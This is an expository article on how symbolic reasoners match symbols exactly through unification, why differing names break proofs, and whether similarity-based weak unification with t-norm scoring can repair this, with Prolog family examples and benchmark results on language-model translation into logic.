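# Exact Symbol Matching in Symbolic AI, and Whether Learned Similarity Can Repair It

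## How a symbolic reasoner decides that two terms match

Symbolic artificial intelligence programs store knowledge as explicit statements, built from names and logical connectives, and reach conclusions by applying rules to them. The facts and rules together are called the knowledge base. Because the conclusion of one rule can satisfy a condition of another, a program can answer questions that no single statement answers. It can also print the steps behind each answer. Prolog, a programming language from the 1970s, works this way, as do many theorem provers (programs that search for logical or mathematical proofs).

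A symbolic reasoner has to decide many times in each proof whether a rule applies to a question. The usual test is simple enough to follow by hand and requires the names in the rule to be the same as those in the question. A rule about grandfatherOf therefore doesn't apply to a question about grandpaOf, although any English speaker would read both names as the same relation. Researchers have tried to loosen the test, at first with tables of similar names and later with similarities learned from data.

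### A family in three lines

Rocktäschel and Riedel (2017), in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, use a family of three generations as their example. Abe is the father of Homer, and Homer is a parent of Bart. As a knowledge base it looks like this:

```
1.  fatherOf(abe, homer)
2.  parentOf(homer, bart)
3.  grandfatherOf(X, Y)  if  fatherOf(X, Z) and parentOf(Z, Y)
```

The names in it are symbols, either predicates (fatherOf, parentOf, grandfatherOf), which name relations, or constants (abe, homer, bart), which name individuals. The capital letters are variables, which can stand for any individual. A term is anything that can fill an argument place, here a constant or a variable. An atom is a predicate applied to its arguments. Line 1 is a single atom, and line 3 contains three.

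Line 3 is a rule. Its conclusion, or head, comes before the "if", and its list of conditions, or body, comes after. The rule holds for every choice of X, Y and Z. Lines 1 and 2 are facts, which Rocktäschel and Riedel define as rules with no conditions and no variables. This definition lets the program treat every line of the knowledge base the same way.

To use line 3, the program needs a substitution, which assigns a value to each variable. With X = abe, Y = bart and Z = homer, the rule becomes "grandfatherOf(abe, bart) if fatherOf(abe, homer) and parentOf(homer, bart)". Its two conditions are now lines 1 and 2, so its conclusion follows. The difficulty is finding that substitution. With three constants and three variables, a program could try all 27 possible substitutions, but with a thousand constants there would be a billion.

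### Unification

Theorem provers of the early 1960s substituted terms for variables and tested the resulting sets of expressions in bulk. In 1965, Robinson's *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* identified the growth of these sets as the main obstacle to efficiency. It built a system of logic around unification, a procedure that directly computes values for variables that make two expressions identical. For two expressions, it works as follows.

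1. Start with an empty substitution.
2. Apply the substitution to both expressions. If they are now identical, stop with success.
3. Otherwise go to the first position at which they differ, and take the part of each expression that begins there. If one of the parts is a variable that does not occur inside the other, add it to the substitution with the other part as its value, and return to step 2. If not, stop with failure.

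The question "Who is Bart's grandfather?" is written grandfatherOf(Q, bart), where Q stands for the unknown person. The program compares this with the head of line 3, grandfatherOf(X, Y). The predicates are the same, and the first difference is that one atom has Q where the other has X. Both are variables, so the program can set X = Q. The atoms are then grandfatherOf(Q, bart) and grandfatherOf(Q, Y), which differ only in the last argument. Setting Y = bart makes them identical.

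Step 2 prevents false matches. If the program tries to unify fatherOf(X, X) with fatherOf(abe, homer), it sets X = abe, applies this everywhere, and then has to match abe with homer. The match fails, as it should, because the pattern fits only someone who is his own father. The proviso in step 3 is needed when terms can nest. Without it, X could be set to successor(X), which would expand forever.

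Robinson proved that the procedure always ends, because each round removes one of finitely many variables. He also proved that if any substitution makes the two expressions identical, the procedure finds the most general one, from which every other follows by filling in more values. In the example, Q = abe, X = abe and Y = bart would also have made the two atoms identical, but only by guessing a value for Q, which the algorithm leaves open.

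In a knowledge base without nested terms, unification comes down to walking along two atoms item by item, with the predicate as the first item. The pseudocode that Rocktäschel and Riedel give for the symbolic version has four cases for an item h in the head of a rule and the item g opposite it in the question:

```
a.  h is a variable               record h = g
b.  g is a variable               record g = h
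c.  h and g are the same symbol   record nothing, go on
d.  otherwise                     FAIL
```

Atoms of different lengths also fail to match. Cases c and d together define exact matching, the rule that two symbols match only if they are the same symbol.

### Backward chaining, with a proof and a failure

Unification compares one question with one line. To search the whole knowledge base, Prolog uses backward chaining, which proves a goal by finding a rule whose conclusion matches it and then proving that rule's conditions. Rocktäschel and Riedel describe this as two functions that call each other. OR tries to unify a goal with the head of every line, and one success is enough. AND applies the substitution found so far to the matched rule's conditions and calls OR on each in turn, and all of them have to succeed.

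For grandfatherOf(Q, bart) the whole search fits in a table.

| Goal | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| grandfatherOf(Q, bart) | fails | fails | matches, with X = Q and Y = bart |
| fatherOf(Q, Z) | matches, with Q = abe and Z = homer | fails | fails |
| parentOf(homer, bart) | fails | matches, with nothing to record | fails |

The second and third goals are the conditions of line 3. The third began as parentOf(Z, bart) and became parentOf(homer, bart) when Z was set to homer in the row above. No conditions remain after that, so the proof is complete, and the answer is the value of Q, abe. If the knowledge base had included another son of Abe, the program might have tried him as Z first, failed to find him among Bart's parents, and gone back for the next candidate.

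Marra, Dumančić and colleagues (2021), in *From Statistical Relational to Neural Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, define a proof as a sequence of deductions that shows a query is true, and draw all the proofs of a query as one tree. The tree branches where several rules could apply and where several conditions must all hold, and its leaves are facts. A program can also work in the opposite direction, from the facts towards the query (forward chaining), using the same comparison to match conditions with facts.

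If the question is instead written as grandpaOf(Q, bart), lines 1 and 2 fail as before. At line 3 the program compares the first items, grandfatherOf in the head and grandpaOf in the goal. Neither is a variable, which rules out cases a and b, and they are different symbols, which rules out case c. That leaves case d, FAIL, so AND never runs and the program never looks for Homer's father, even though the knowledge base contains both facts it needs. The search ends after three comparisons, with the same outcome as for a relation that does not hold, such as grandfatherOf(bart, abe).

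Some Prolog systems raise an error when no line defines a predicate, but an unknown constant raises no such error. The question grandfatherOf(Q, bartholomew) matches line 3, since Y accepts any value, and the program then finds Abe and Homer. It fails only at the end, when the last item of parentOf(homer, bartholomew) does not match the last item of line 2.

### Why the names make no difference

It is tempting to say that the program should have noticed how alike the two words are. But it has no access to anything that could be alike. Here is the same knowledge base after a consistent renaming:

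```
1.  p1(c1, c2)
2.  p2(c2, c3)
3.  p3(X, Y)  if  p1(X, Z) and p2(Z, Y)
```

The question becomes p3(Q, c3), the search makes the same nine comparisons with the same nine outcomes, and the answer is c1, which translates back to abe. This is no accident of the example. The only thing the four cases ever ask about two symbols is whether they are the same, and a renaming that gives each symbol its own new name leaves every answer to that question as it was. So every proof in the old knowledge base has a counterpart in the new one, and no conclusion appears or disappears. (Built-in operations such as arithmetic are an exception, since the language itself fixes their names.)

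Fokoue, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2023), in *An Ensemble Approach for Automated Theorem Proving*, call the names of predicates, functions and constants "irrelevant artifacts" for this reason. This mattered to them because they were training neural networks to guide a theorem prover, and a network that had learned to rely on particular names could make mistakes on new problems where, say, the functions f and g were swapped. They add that the axioms and the statement to be proved fully specify what the names mean. In the family example, the meaning of grandfatherOf is only its place in line 3. The symbol grandpaOf appears in none of the lines. After the renaming it would be p4, and nothing would link p4 to p3 rather than to p1 or p2.

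The two words fail to match because the person asking renamed "grandfatherOf" to "grandpaOf" in the question but nowhere else. Someone could repair this case by adding a fourth line, "grandpaOf(X, Y) if grandfatherOf(X, Y)", after which the question leads to Abe in one more step. The knowledge that the two words mean the same thing would then come from whoever wrote that line.

AI researchers have long known that readable names easily mislead the people who choose them. In 1976 Drew McDermott proposed that programmers test a program by replacing its suggestive names with machine-generated ones and seeing whether it still looks impressive. *Truly Part of You*, an essay on Read the Sequences, retells this test. A statement that happiness is a STATE-OF-MIND becomes a statement that happiness is a G1073. The essay then replaces all the names, including "happiness", and a reader can no longer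 recover them or tell whether the program was about happiness or hamburgers.

### What the strict test is good for

Despite its drawbacks, exact matching helps inference meet Robinson's two requirements. An inference principle must be sound, meaning that it yields only logical consequences of the premises, and effective, meaning that an algorithm can always decide whether someone has applied it correctly. After unification succeeds, the goal and the head of the rule are identical, character for character, so proving the rule's conditions proves the goal itself rather than a similar statement. Anyone can check a step by repeating the comparison, which will give the same result.

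The test also takes little computation. A program can store each symbol as a number, so comparing two symbols takes a single machine operation, and it can reject a line as soon as one item fails to match. Six of the nine comparisons in the table ended at the predicate. In a large knowledge base nearly all of them do, which is much of the reason the search stays manageable.

Exact matching matters most in long proofs. Traditional logic, as Robinson describes it, kept each step small enough for a person to grasp as correct in one act of thought, so that a long chain of steps could lead them safely to a conclusion they would never have accepted in one leap. This works because two terms either match or don't, which makes the fiftieth step as secure as the first. If each match instead had an independent 95 percent chance of being right, a proof with twenty matches would have only about a 36 percent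 chance of containing no mistakes. Exact matching does not guard against false premises, so if someone has entered a false fact about Homer, the program will derive false conclusions from it by valid steps.

### Embeddings, distance and cosine similarity

*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2025), repeats the linguist Barbara Partee's joke that the meaning of life is LIFE′, the same word in logicians' notation. An embedding instead represents a symbol or a text as a vector, a list of numbers that a program learns from data and that gives a point in space. The simplest embeddings in the textbook count how often other words appear near a given word in Wikipedia. For the neighbours "computer" and "pie", the counts are (2, 442) for cherry, (0, 60) for strawberry and (1670, 5) for digital. Each pair is a point on a plane, and the distance between two points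 is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. From cherry to strawberry that is √(2² + 382²), or about 382, and from cherry to digital it is about 1,724. Modern embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, set by training instead of counting, but the distance formula is the same.

Cherry and strawberry are still 382 apart, almost entirely because cherry turns up near "pie" more often. The proportions of their counts are nearly equal, and cosine similarity measures this by comparing the directions of two vectors and ignoring their lengths. It multiplies the vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the product of the two lengths:

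$$\cos(\text{cherry}, \text{strawberry}) = \frac{2 \times 0 + 442 \times 60}{\sqrt{2^2 + 442^2} \times \sqrt{0^2 + 60^2}} \approx 1.000$$

For strawberry and digital, the same calculation gives about 0.003. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Both measures give a number, whereas the prover's four cases give only a match or a failure. Rocktäschel and Riedel proposed replacing cases c and d with a score computed from distance.

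## Why exact matching fails in practice

Replacing equality with a distance is worth the trouble only if equality often gives the wrong answer because of mismatched names. Mismatched names caused the failure in the grandpaOf question, but a program can also fail to name Bart's grandfather for reasons that a more lenient comparison of names would not fix.

### Failures of name and other failures

A system is brittle if it fails abruptly when an input differs slightly from what its designers foresaw. One cause is vocabulary mismatch, in which the program has all the knowledge it needs, but the knowledge base and the question use different names for the same thing. Three other faults are easy to confuse with vocabulary mismatch.

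| Fault | Example from the family | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary mismatch | The question has grandpaOf where the rule has grandfatherOf | No proof |
| Missing knowledge | Nobody entered parentOf(homer, bart) | No proof |
| Wrong rule | The rule for grandfatherOf has parentOf in both conditions, so grandmothers qualify too | A false answer |
| One name for two things | The symbol abe stands for both Abe Simpson and Abraham Lincoln | A false answer, such as that Bart's grandfather was president |

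Vocabulary mismatch and missing knowledge look the same because both end in a search without a proof. We can tell them apart by replacing the name in the question with the knowledge base's name for the same thing. If the search then finds a proof, the mismatch caused the original failure. The program did lack the knowledge that "grandpa" means "grandfather", but that is knowledge about words, and supplying it requires no new fact about Abe, Homer or Bart.

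In a knowledge base like this one, looser matching only adds proofs, so it can't repair a wrong rule. It makes the confusion worse when one name already refers to two people, and when a fact is missing, it may supply a false one.

### Six pairs of names

A lenient matcher must accept some inexact matches and reject others. Six pairs of names from the family example (Lisa is Bart's sister) show how much the right treatment varies. One pair involves entailment, the one-way relation in which the truth of one statement guarantees the truth of another.

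| Names | Relation in meaning | Correct treatment |
|---|---|---|
| grandfatherOf, grandpaOf | Same meaning | Match in both directions |
| fatherOf, parentOf | One-way entailment | A fatherOf fact answers a parentOf question, but not the reverse |
| fatherOf, motherOf | Alike but exclusive | Never match |
| parentOf, childOf | Inverse | Match only if the two arguments change places |
| abe, abraham_simpson | One person | Match in both directions |
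| bart, lisa | Similar but distinct people | Never match |

Either name in a pair could be the one in the question, so there are twelve possible matches. If the arguments keep their positions, five should succeed. Exact matching rejects all twelve, so it is right about seven and wrong about five. Each wrong rejection leaves the user without an answer. A matcher that accepted all twelve would make seven mistakes, each of which could add a false statement to a proof.

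Bart and Lisa have the same parents and the same grandfather, so most of what a family knowledge base contains about one of them is also true of the other. A method that judges names by the facts around them will therefore have little evidence to tell the two apart.

### Expert systems without common sense

Complaints about brittleness go back to expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge of one domain. McCarthy (1984) called them brittle in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers intended and usually didn't recognise their own limitations.

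McCarthy's main example was MYCIN, which advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. MYCIN was a production system, a collection of rules that each pair a pattern with an action. It matched patterns against its database much as a prover matches goals against facts, and carried out a rule's action when the pattern fitted. Used as intended, MYCIN scored about as well as experts in bacterial diseases. But doctors came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after the program was finished, and MYCIN returned "unrecognized response" when given a bacterium it had no entry for. When someone entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended only two weeks of tetracycline. McCarthy remarked that this would presumably kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then.

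Both of McCarthy's examples are good evidence of brittleness, and they show that a fair part of it comes from missing knowledge rather than mismatched names. MYCIN had no information about the Legionnaires' bacterium under any name, so a looser match could at best have returned the treatment for some other organism. It did match cholera, but it did not represent what the disease does to a patient, because its variables covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and treatments but not illness or death.

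Douglas Lenat, Mayank Prakash and Mary Shepherd named brittleness in the title of their 1985 article about Cyc, a project to build by hand a very large knowledge base of everyday facts and rules of thumb. They hoped that when a program's specialised rules did not cover a case, it could fall back on general knowledge or on an analogy with something already in the knowledge base. On this view, the grandpaOf failure is another gap in the knowledge base for someone to fill.

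### How rarely people choose the same word

Psychologists at Bell Laboratories measured vocabulary mismatch itself because they wanted to know what words people would type into a computer. George Furnas and three colleagues described one experiment in the Bell System Technical Journal's *Human Factors and Behavioral Science* (1983). Students looked at a text marked with an author's corrections and wrote instructions telling another typist what to do. The text had two examples each of 25 kinds of correction, such as deleting a word or moving a line. The researchers kept only the main verb or phrase of each instruction.

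Two people chose the same verb for a given correction with a probability of 0.08. When one person met the same kind of correction twice, the probability was 0.34. So an author who writes a rule one day and a question the next might well use different words for the same thing. For 24 of the 25 kinds of correction, the command name in the laboratory's popular text editor was not the word people gave most often. They preferred "omit" to "delete", for instance.

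Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) found in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* that two people favoured the same term with a probability below 0.20 in all five domains they reported on. In their simulations, a system that accepted only its designer's favourite word for each thing failed 80 to 90 percent of the time in many common situations.

A proof needs several names to match, which compounds the problem. The grandfather proof has three matches between predicates. If different people had chosen the names on the two sides independently, and each pair had a 0.2 probability of agreeing, all three would match less than 1 percent of the time. Real knowledge bases do far better because an author can look up the names already in use, whereas the Bell figures describe people who name things without looking.

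People cope with this variety much better than programs do. In another of the 1983 studies, students described common objects without naming them, and 25 other people guessed the objects correctly about 80 percent of the time. But the guessers had descriptions averaging eight words and their knowledge of the world, and a prover comparing two predicates has neither.

### The same failure in databases and analogies

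Database joins, like provers and production systems, depend on identical names. A join combines rows from two tables when they hold the same value in a chosen column. If a retirement home lists a resident as abraham_simpson and a pharmacy lists him as abe, a join on the name column returns no row for him. It also raises no error, so a nurse reading the result would see only a list without him.

Programs that draw analogies can fail in a similar way. The Structure-Mapping Engine, which Brian Falkenhainer, Kenneth Forbus and Dedre Gentner built in the 1980s, compares two descriptions by looking for relations they share. The objects can differ, so an atom's nucleus can correspond to the sun, but the relations must be identical. If electrons "revolve around" the nucleus in one description and planets "orbit" the sun in the other, the program misses that part of the analogy.

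### Language models as translators

Researchers now often use a language model to translate a text and a question into logical formulas, and a conventional prover to do the reasoning. With one such prover, Prover9, a system can label a conclusion True if the premises prove it, False if they prove its negation, and Uncertain if they prove neither. If the model uses one name for a relation in the first sentence and another name for it in the fifth, the prover treats them as two relations, because it can't draw on the model's knowledge of English.

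*LogicPO* (Vishwanadha, Ghosal and Aditya, 2025) often found models using different predicate names for the same relation. In one problem, Susan flies to LGA airport, and a person can't depart from and arrive at the same airport. It should follow that Susan doesn't fly from LGA. But one model used DepartFrom and ArriveAt in the rule, and FliesFrom and FliesTo in the statements about Susan, so the rule never applied to her.

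Their showcase example is less clear-cut. It comes from FOLIO, a collection of reasoning problems that experts wrote in English, and concerns the SAT, the American college admission test. The SAT originally didn't follow high-school curricula, but the 2016 version reflects them more closely. The question is whether the test has been better aligned since 2016, and the right answer is True. A faulty translation includes these lines:

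```
Premise 3.   for every x:  SAT(x) and not AlignedWithHighSchool(x)
Premise 4.   for every x:  if SAT2016(x) then AlignedWithHighSchool(x)
Conclusion.  for every x:  Since2016(x) and AlignedWithHighSchool(x)
```

The name changes from SAT2016 in premise 4 to Since2016 in the conclusion, but this mismatch did not cause the False label. The label is False because premise 3 means that nothing is aligned, while the conclusion means that everything is. The conclusion should have used "if ... then" instead of "and". Correcting only that changes the label to Uncertain, because nothing connects Since2016 with SAT2016. Correcting the name as well makes the conclusion the same as premise 4, so the label becomes True. The translation that Vishwanadha and colleagues kept as the good one has consistent names and the label True, yet it contains the same faulty premise 3. Consistent names are necessary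 for a good translation but far from sufficient.

Vishwanadha and colleagues trained small open models to translate whole problems at once. The best model reached the right label on 70 percent of FOLIO's validation problems and a wrong one on 25 percent. The remaining 5 percent had syntax errors. They sorted errors by hand into categories for syntax, information stated in the text, and information the text leaves implicit. No category isolates differences in naming, so their share of the 25 percent is unknown.

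Translating one sentence at a time should make names drift more, because the model has no access to the names it used before. Putra, Basuki and colleagues (2026) translate this way in *NL2Logic*, and guard against drift by asking the model for the base form of each word, such as the present tense of a verb. They concede that this doesn't resolve every case. Their system would produce two unrelated relations, father and parent, from "John is the father of Alice" and "John is the parent of Alice". Declaring the two names synonymous would be a mistake, because they are the one-way pair from the table above. Putra and colleagues suggest writing "father" as "parent and male" instead, which requires the context of both sentences.

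Their results show that correct syntax does not ensure correct answers. With their translator inside an existing reasoning system, 99 percent of the output would run with any of the 13 language models tested. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 91 percent on ProofWriter, whose sentences are generated by a program from a small vocabulary, but only 38 percent on FOLIO, where guessing among three labels would get about a third right. Drifting names would produce a gap like this, but so would FOLIO's longer and more complex sentences. The two common errors of meaning that Putra and colleagues describe also have nothing to do with synonyms. Hidden negation, as in "unable", can send the translator into a loop, and the translator sometimes applies "not" and "and" in the wrong order.

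A clearer case of a mismatch comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning*. Their system, SSR, can drop whole statements that it has little confidence in when the translated premises conflict, but it doesn't match different names. In one FOLIO problem, everyone is either a Grand Slam champion or an Oscar-nominated actor, and the question is whether Djokovic lives in a tax haven. The answer is True because both alternatives lead there:

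```
actor     →  celebrity  →  Well_paid  →  Lives_in_tax_havens
champion  →  tennis player  →  athlete, famous  →  Lives_in_well_paid
```

The second chain stops one step short because of an error in the English text ("lives in well paid"). The language model copied the error into a predicate, Lives_in_well_paid, which matches no rule's condition. SSR treated this mismatch in names as missing knowledge and searched for a single extra fact that would settle the question. It proposed that Djokovic is an Oscar-nominated actor. The language model didn't confirm this, and SSR answered Unknown.

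Wang and colleagues list five causes of failure: unaligned names, misidentified objects, malformed predicates, trouble with irrelevant sentences and mistranslated questions. They think better normalisation could in principle fix the unaligned names, but that misidentified objects and mistranslated questions reflect a deeper misunderstanding of the text. They chose their examples for variety and do not report how often each cause occurs. They do report that with a 7-billion-parameter model, 106 of 199 FOLIO problems had translations too damaged for the solver to use.

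*DatalogBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts errors in model-written programs, though mostly errors other than failed exact matches. It tested newer models on 136 tasks in Datalog, a relative of Prolog for querying databases. Each prompt contained a question in English and the exact names of the relations to use. Of 9,792 programs, 27.2 percent failed to compile and 14.8 percent compiled but computed the wrong relations. The most common cause of compilation failure, at 37.0 percent, was a helper predicate that the model had invented but never declared.

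In 885 programs, the only compile errors concerned undefined helper predicates. These were not vocabulary mismatches, though they look like naming errors. Li and colleagues added the missing declarations automatically, without changing any rule, and 534 of the programs then gave exactly the right results, so the models must have used their invented names consistently in those programs. Coding agents, which can run a program and read the error messages, removed nearly all the compile failures. With GPT 5.6 Sol, these fell from 35.0 to 0.3 per run of 136 tasks, while programs that compiled but were not exactly right fell only from 28.7 to 22.7. Most of the remaining failures were in recursive tasks, where a relation's definition refers to itself.

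Some of the wrong programs in *DatalogBench* miss distinctions like those in the harder pairs in the table. In 37 of 132 calls to two built-in text-matching operations, the models put the arguments in the wrong order, which is like confusing parentOf with childOf, but within a single name. One such program compiled, ran and returned nothing. In another task, Claude Opus 5 seems to have inferred from the name RevSameGen ("same generation") that the relation must hold in both directions. Neither the definition nor the data supported this, and the program produced 3,200 false results alongside 3,203 true ones.

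### Would an agreed vocabulary be enough?

Loose matching would be unnecessary if people and programs all used the same list of names. *DatalogBench* is good evidence for this view. The prompt fixed the names of the relations, the compiler rejected any unknown names, and naming failures nearly vanished when an agent read the error messages. MYCIN's designers also controlled the vocabulary, by having the program ask the questions and letting users type only single words or standard phrases. People can learn a short list of names, and in a follow-up, the Bell researchers showed that even the text editor with the unpopular command names caused beginners no trouble at first.

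But an agreed list of symbols works only where someone controls both sides of the match. It is little use to people who have never seen it, or for joining two knowledge bases that were built separately. Free text also makes the list hard to complete. For example, SSR's translation rules turn "The cat chases the mouse" into Chase_mouse(cat), which avoids errors in the order of the arguments but creates a separate predicate for each animal being chased. Developers can instead have a language model merge the names after translation and before the proof starts. This form of term alignment (mapping different names for the same thing to one agreed symbol) is a serious alternative to matching by similarity.

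The other remedy is to leave the names as they are and connect them with rules, like the extra line that would have repaired the grandpaOf question. Two other pairs need rules of their own:

```
parentOf(X, Y)  if  fatherOf(X, Y)
childOf(Y, X)   if  parentOf(X, Y)
```

Such rules handle the family pairs better than any similarity score could. The first rule holds in one direction only, and the second swaps the arguments. Stating that abe and abraham_simpson are equal would let those names match, while fatherOf and motherOf need no rule, and neither do bart and lisa. Every proof stays exact, but someone has to think of each name in advance.

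The Bell data suggest how hard that is. In the study of common objects, more than 340 words turned up only once, and the number of different words kept growing as the researchers collected more data. Furnas and colleagues report that rich, weighted lists of aliases can raise success rates three- to fivefold (1987 paper, quoted in Durusau, 2010, *Topic Maps and the "Vocabulary Problem"*). But if one attempt in seven succeeds initially, tripling that rate still leaves more than half of attempts unsuccessful.

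Longer lists also cause errors when one word has several meanings. In the editing study, people used the verb "change" 60 times for replacing text, 41 times for transposing, 30 each for inserting and moving, and 22 for deleting. If a programmer declared "change" synonymous with all five, the program could prove that inserting is the same as deleting. Weights avoid this by letting the program treat "change" as probably meaning "replace" while keeping the other meanings possible. The list of synonyms then becomes a table of graded similarities, with numbers taken from what people wrote.

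### The argument for learned similarity

Nobody could carry out a survey like that for every pair of names in a large knowledge base, and guessing the numbers by hand brings difficulties of its own. Hence the proposal to learn them. The case for it rests on four premises:

1. Many failures of exact matching are differences of name.
2. Hand-written remedies do not cover them.
3. Embeddings place terms with the same meaning closest together.
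4. Closeness can stand in for equality in a proof.

If all four hold, a prover that compares embeddings should recover the lost proofs without anyone having to foresee the names.

The Bell experiments support the claim about names when people choose their words freely. The evidence is weaker for language models. *LogicPO* and SSR both contain real cases, but neither gives a count, and many of the other failures come from bad syntax, misread sentences and faulty logic. The claim about hand-written remedies holds for open vocabularies but not for closed ones, as *DatalogBench* shows.

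Whether embeddings put the right terms together depends on the data and training. For a single cut-off to accept pairs that mean the same thing and reject pairs that are only related, grandpaOf must be closer to grandfatherOf than grandmotherOf is, and abraham_simpson must be closer to abe than lisa is to bart.

Even if the embeddings were perfect, closeness might not be able to replace equality. If a equals b and b equals c, then a equals c, so a prover can chain equalities over any number of steps. Close matches can't be chained this way because their distances can add up. A program that accepts any match within a distance of 1 could match a to b and b to c, and so reach a symbol at a distance of 2 from a, which it would have rejected in a direct comparison.

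## Weak unification: logic with a table of similarities

A prover that accepts inexact matches needs a property weaker than the transitivity of equality to control what happens when one match follows another. Around 2000, logic programmers found one by assuming that they already had a table of similarity scores for pairs of symbols. They worked out what conditions the table must satisfy and how unification has to change to use it. The resulting method, weak unification, lets different symbols match with a penalty taken from the table.

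### Conditions on the table

Let R(a, b) be the score of the symbols a and b, a number from 0 to 1. Dundua and Kutsia (2025), in *Higher-Order Pattern Unification Modulo Similarity Relations*, give the standard definitions, which rest on three conditions:

```
Reflexive     R(a, a) = 1
Symmetric     R(a, b) = R(b, a)
Transitive    R(a, c) ≥ R(a, b) ⊗ R(b, c)
```

The sign ⊗ stands for a t-norm, an operation that combines two scores into one. The order and grouping of the scores must make no difference, raising a score must never lower the result, and combining a score with 1 must leave it unchanged. Three t-norms are common:

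| T-norm | x ⊗ y | 0.9 ⊗ 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | the smaller of x and y | 0.8 |
| Product | x × y | 0.72 |
| Łukasiewicz | x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative | 0.7 |

A similarity relation is a table that is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. A proximity relation is reflexive and symmetric but need not be transitive.

The strength of the transitivity requirement depends on the t-norm. Suppose that grandfatherOf and grandpaOf score 0.9, and that grandpaOf and grampsOf score 0.8. Then grandfatherOf and grampsOf must score at least 0.8 under the minimum, 0.72 under the product and 0.7 under the Łukasiewicz t-norm. If we define the distance between two symbols as 1 − R, the Łukasiewicz condition is the triangle inequality. In this example, the first two distances are 0.1 and 0.2, so the third can be at most their sum, 0.3.

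### Unification with a running score

Later work builds on the algorithm in Sessa (2002), *Approximate reasoning by similarity-based SLD resolution*. The algorithm changes ordinary unification very little. Aït-Kaci and Pasi (2017), in *Lattice Operations on Terms over Similar Signatures*, rewrite it as four rules and point out that only one can lower the score. For atoms without nested terms, the change fits into the four cases that compare an item h in the head of a rule with the corresponding item g in the question. The program starts with a score of 1 and a threshold λ.

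```
a.  h is a variable        record h = g
b.  g is a variable        record g = h
c.  R(h, g) ≥ λ            score = score ⊗ R(h, g), go on
d.  otherwise              FAIL
```

Identical symbols fall under case c, where R(h, h) = 1 leaves the score as it was. A variable still takes its value outright, at no cost. If every pair of different symbols scores 0, this is ordinary unification. (With t-norms other than the minimum, the program also has to check that the running score itself stays at or above λ.)

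SLD resolution, Prolog's form of backward chaining, needs a similarly small change. The program carries the score from one step of the proof to the next, combines it with the score of each new match, and abandons a branch when the combined score falls below λ.

Suppose the table gives grandpaOf and grandfatherOf a score of 0.9. The question grandpaOf(Q, bart), which failed after three comparisons in Prolog, now succeeds:

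| Goal | Matches | Score of the match | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|
| grandpaOf(Q, bart) | line 3, with X = Q and Y = bart | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| fatherOf(Q, Z) | line 1, with Q = abe and Z = homer | 1 | 0.9 |
| parentOf(homer, bart) | line 2 | 1 | 0.9 |

The answer is abe, with a score of 0.9. Suppose instead that line 1 had been dadOf(abe, homer), and that dadOf and fatherOf have a similarity of 0.8. The proof then contains two inexact matches. Its score is 0.8 if we take the minimum and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 if we take the product, so a threshold of 0.75 would accept the answer only with the minimum.

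The gap widens with the length of the proof. Twenty matches of 0.9 still score 0.9 under the minimum, because a proof is then as good as its worst match. Under the product they score about 0.12, and a threshold of 0.5 would stop the proof at the seventh. The product looks like the more cautious choice for long chains. But it causes trouble for the algorithm, as a counterexample from Dundua and Kutsia shows. In the family's names, it compares these two atoms:

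```
sameMan(X, X, X)
sameMan(abe, abraham_simpson, abraham_simpson)
```

Let abe and abraham_simpson have a similarity of 0.5, and let the threshold be 0.3. Setting X = abraham_simpson requires one inexact match, for a score of 0.5. But the algorithm takes the arguments in order and sets X = abe, which requires two inexact matches. Multiplying their scores gives 0.25, which is below the threshold, so the algorithm reports failure although a solution exists. If it takes the minimum instead, both choices score 0.5. Repeating a match doesn't lower the minimum, so the first choice is never worse than another. The problem also disappears if no variable occurs twice.

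Weak unification can't handle two of the six pairs of family names correctly, whichever t-norm it uses. Because the table is symmetric, any score that lets a fatherOf fact answer a parentOf question also lets a parentOf fact answer a fatherOf question. The algorithm also compares arguments position by position, so it can't match parentOf with childOf correctly. Aït-Kaci and Pasi fix the second problem by storing a map of argument positions with each score. In their example, person(Name, SSN, Address) matches individual(Name, DoB, SSN, Address) with a score of 0.9, and the algorithm ignores the date of birth because person has no corresponding argument. A map that swaps the two positions would let parentOf match childOf correctly.

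### Cutting the table at a threshold

A threshold λ turns the graded table into a yes-or-no relation, in which two symbols match if they score at least λ. When transitivity is defined with the minimum, R(a, c) is at least the smaller of R(a, b) and R(b, c). So if a matches b and b matches c, then a matches c, just as with equality. Each symbol therefore belongs to exactly one class, and it matches only the symbols in that class.

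Suppose that grandfatherOf and grandpaOf score 0.9, and that each of them scores 0.6 with grandparentOf. The classes then depend on the threshold as follows:

| Threshold | Classes |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | {grandfatherOf}, {grandpaOf}, {grandparentOf} |
| 0.9 | {grandfatherOf, grandpaOf}, {grandparentOf} |
| 0.6 | {grandfatherOf, grandpaOf, grandparentOf} |

Lowering the threshold can only merge classes, and the names within a class behave as synonyms. For a fixed threshold, someone could therefore replace every symbol with a name for its class and run the program in ordinary Prolog. *Similarity-based Reasoning in Qualified Logic Programming* (2010) compares the two approaches on an example in which the symbols c and d score 0.9. Weak unification gives the answer X = c(U), Y = d(U). The renamed program gives the same answer apart from the renaming, X = e(U), Y = e(U), where e names the class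 that contains c and d.

For any single threshold, then, a plain list of synonyms would give the same answers. The table also gives each answer a score, so a user can rank the answers, and it lets the user change the threshold without editing any rules.

The product doesn't guarantee this. If a and b score 0.9, and b and c score 0.9, product-transitivity allows a and c to score only 0.81. At a threshold of 0.85, a matches b and b matches c, but a doesn't match c. Distances had the same problem. The minimum avoids it, but only by ruling out terms that lie between two others, as Maene and De Raedt (2023) prove in *Soft-Unification in Deep Probabilistic Logic*.

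### What goes wrong without transitivity

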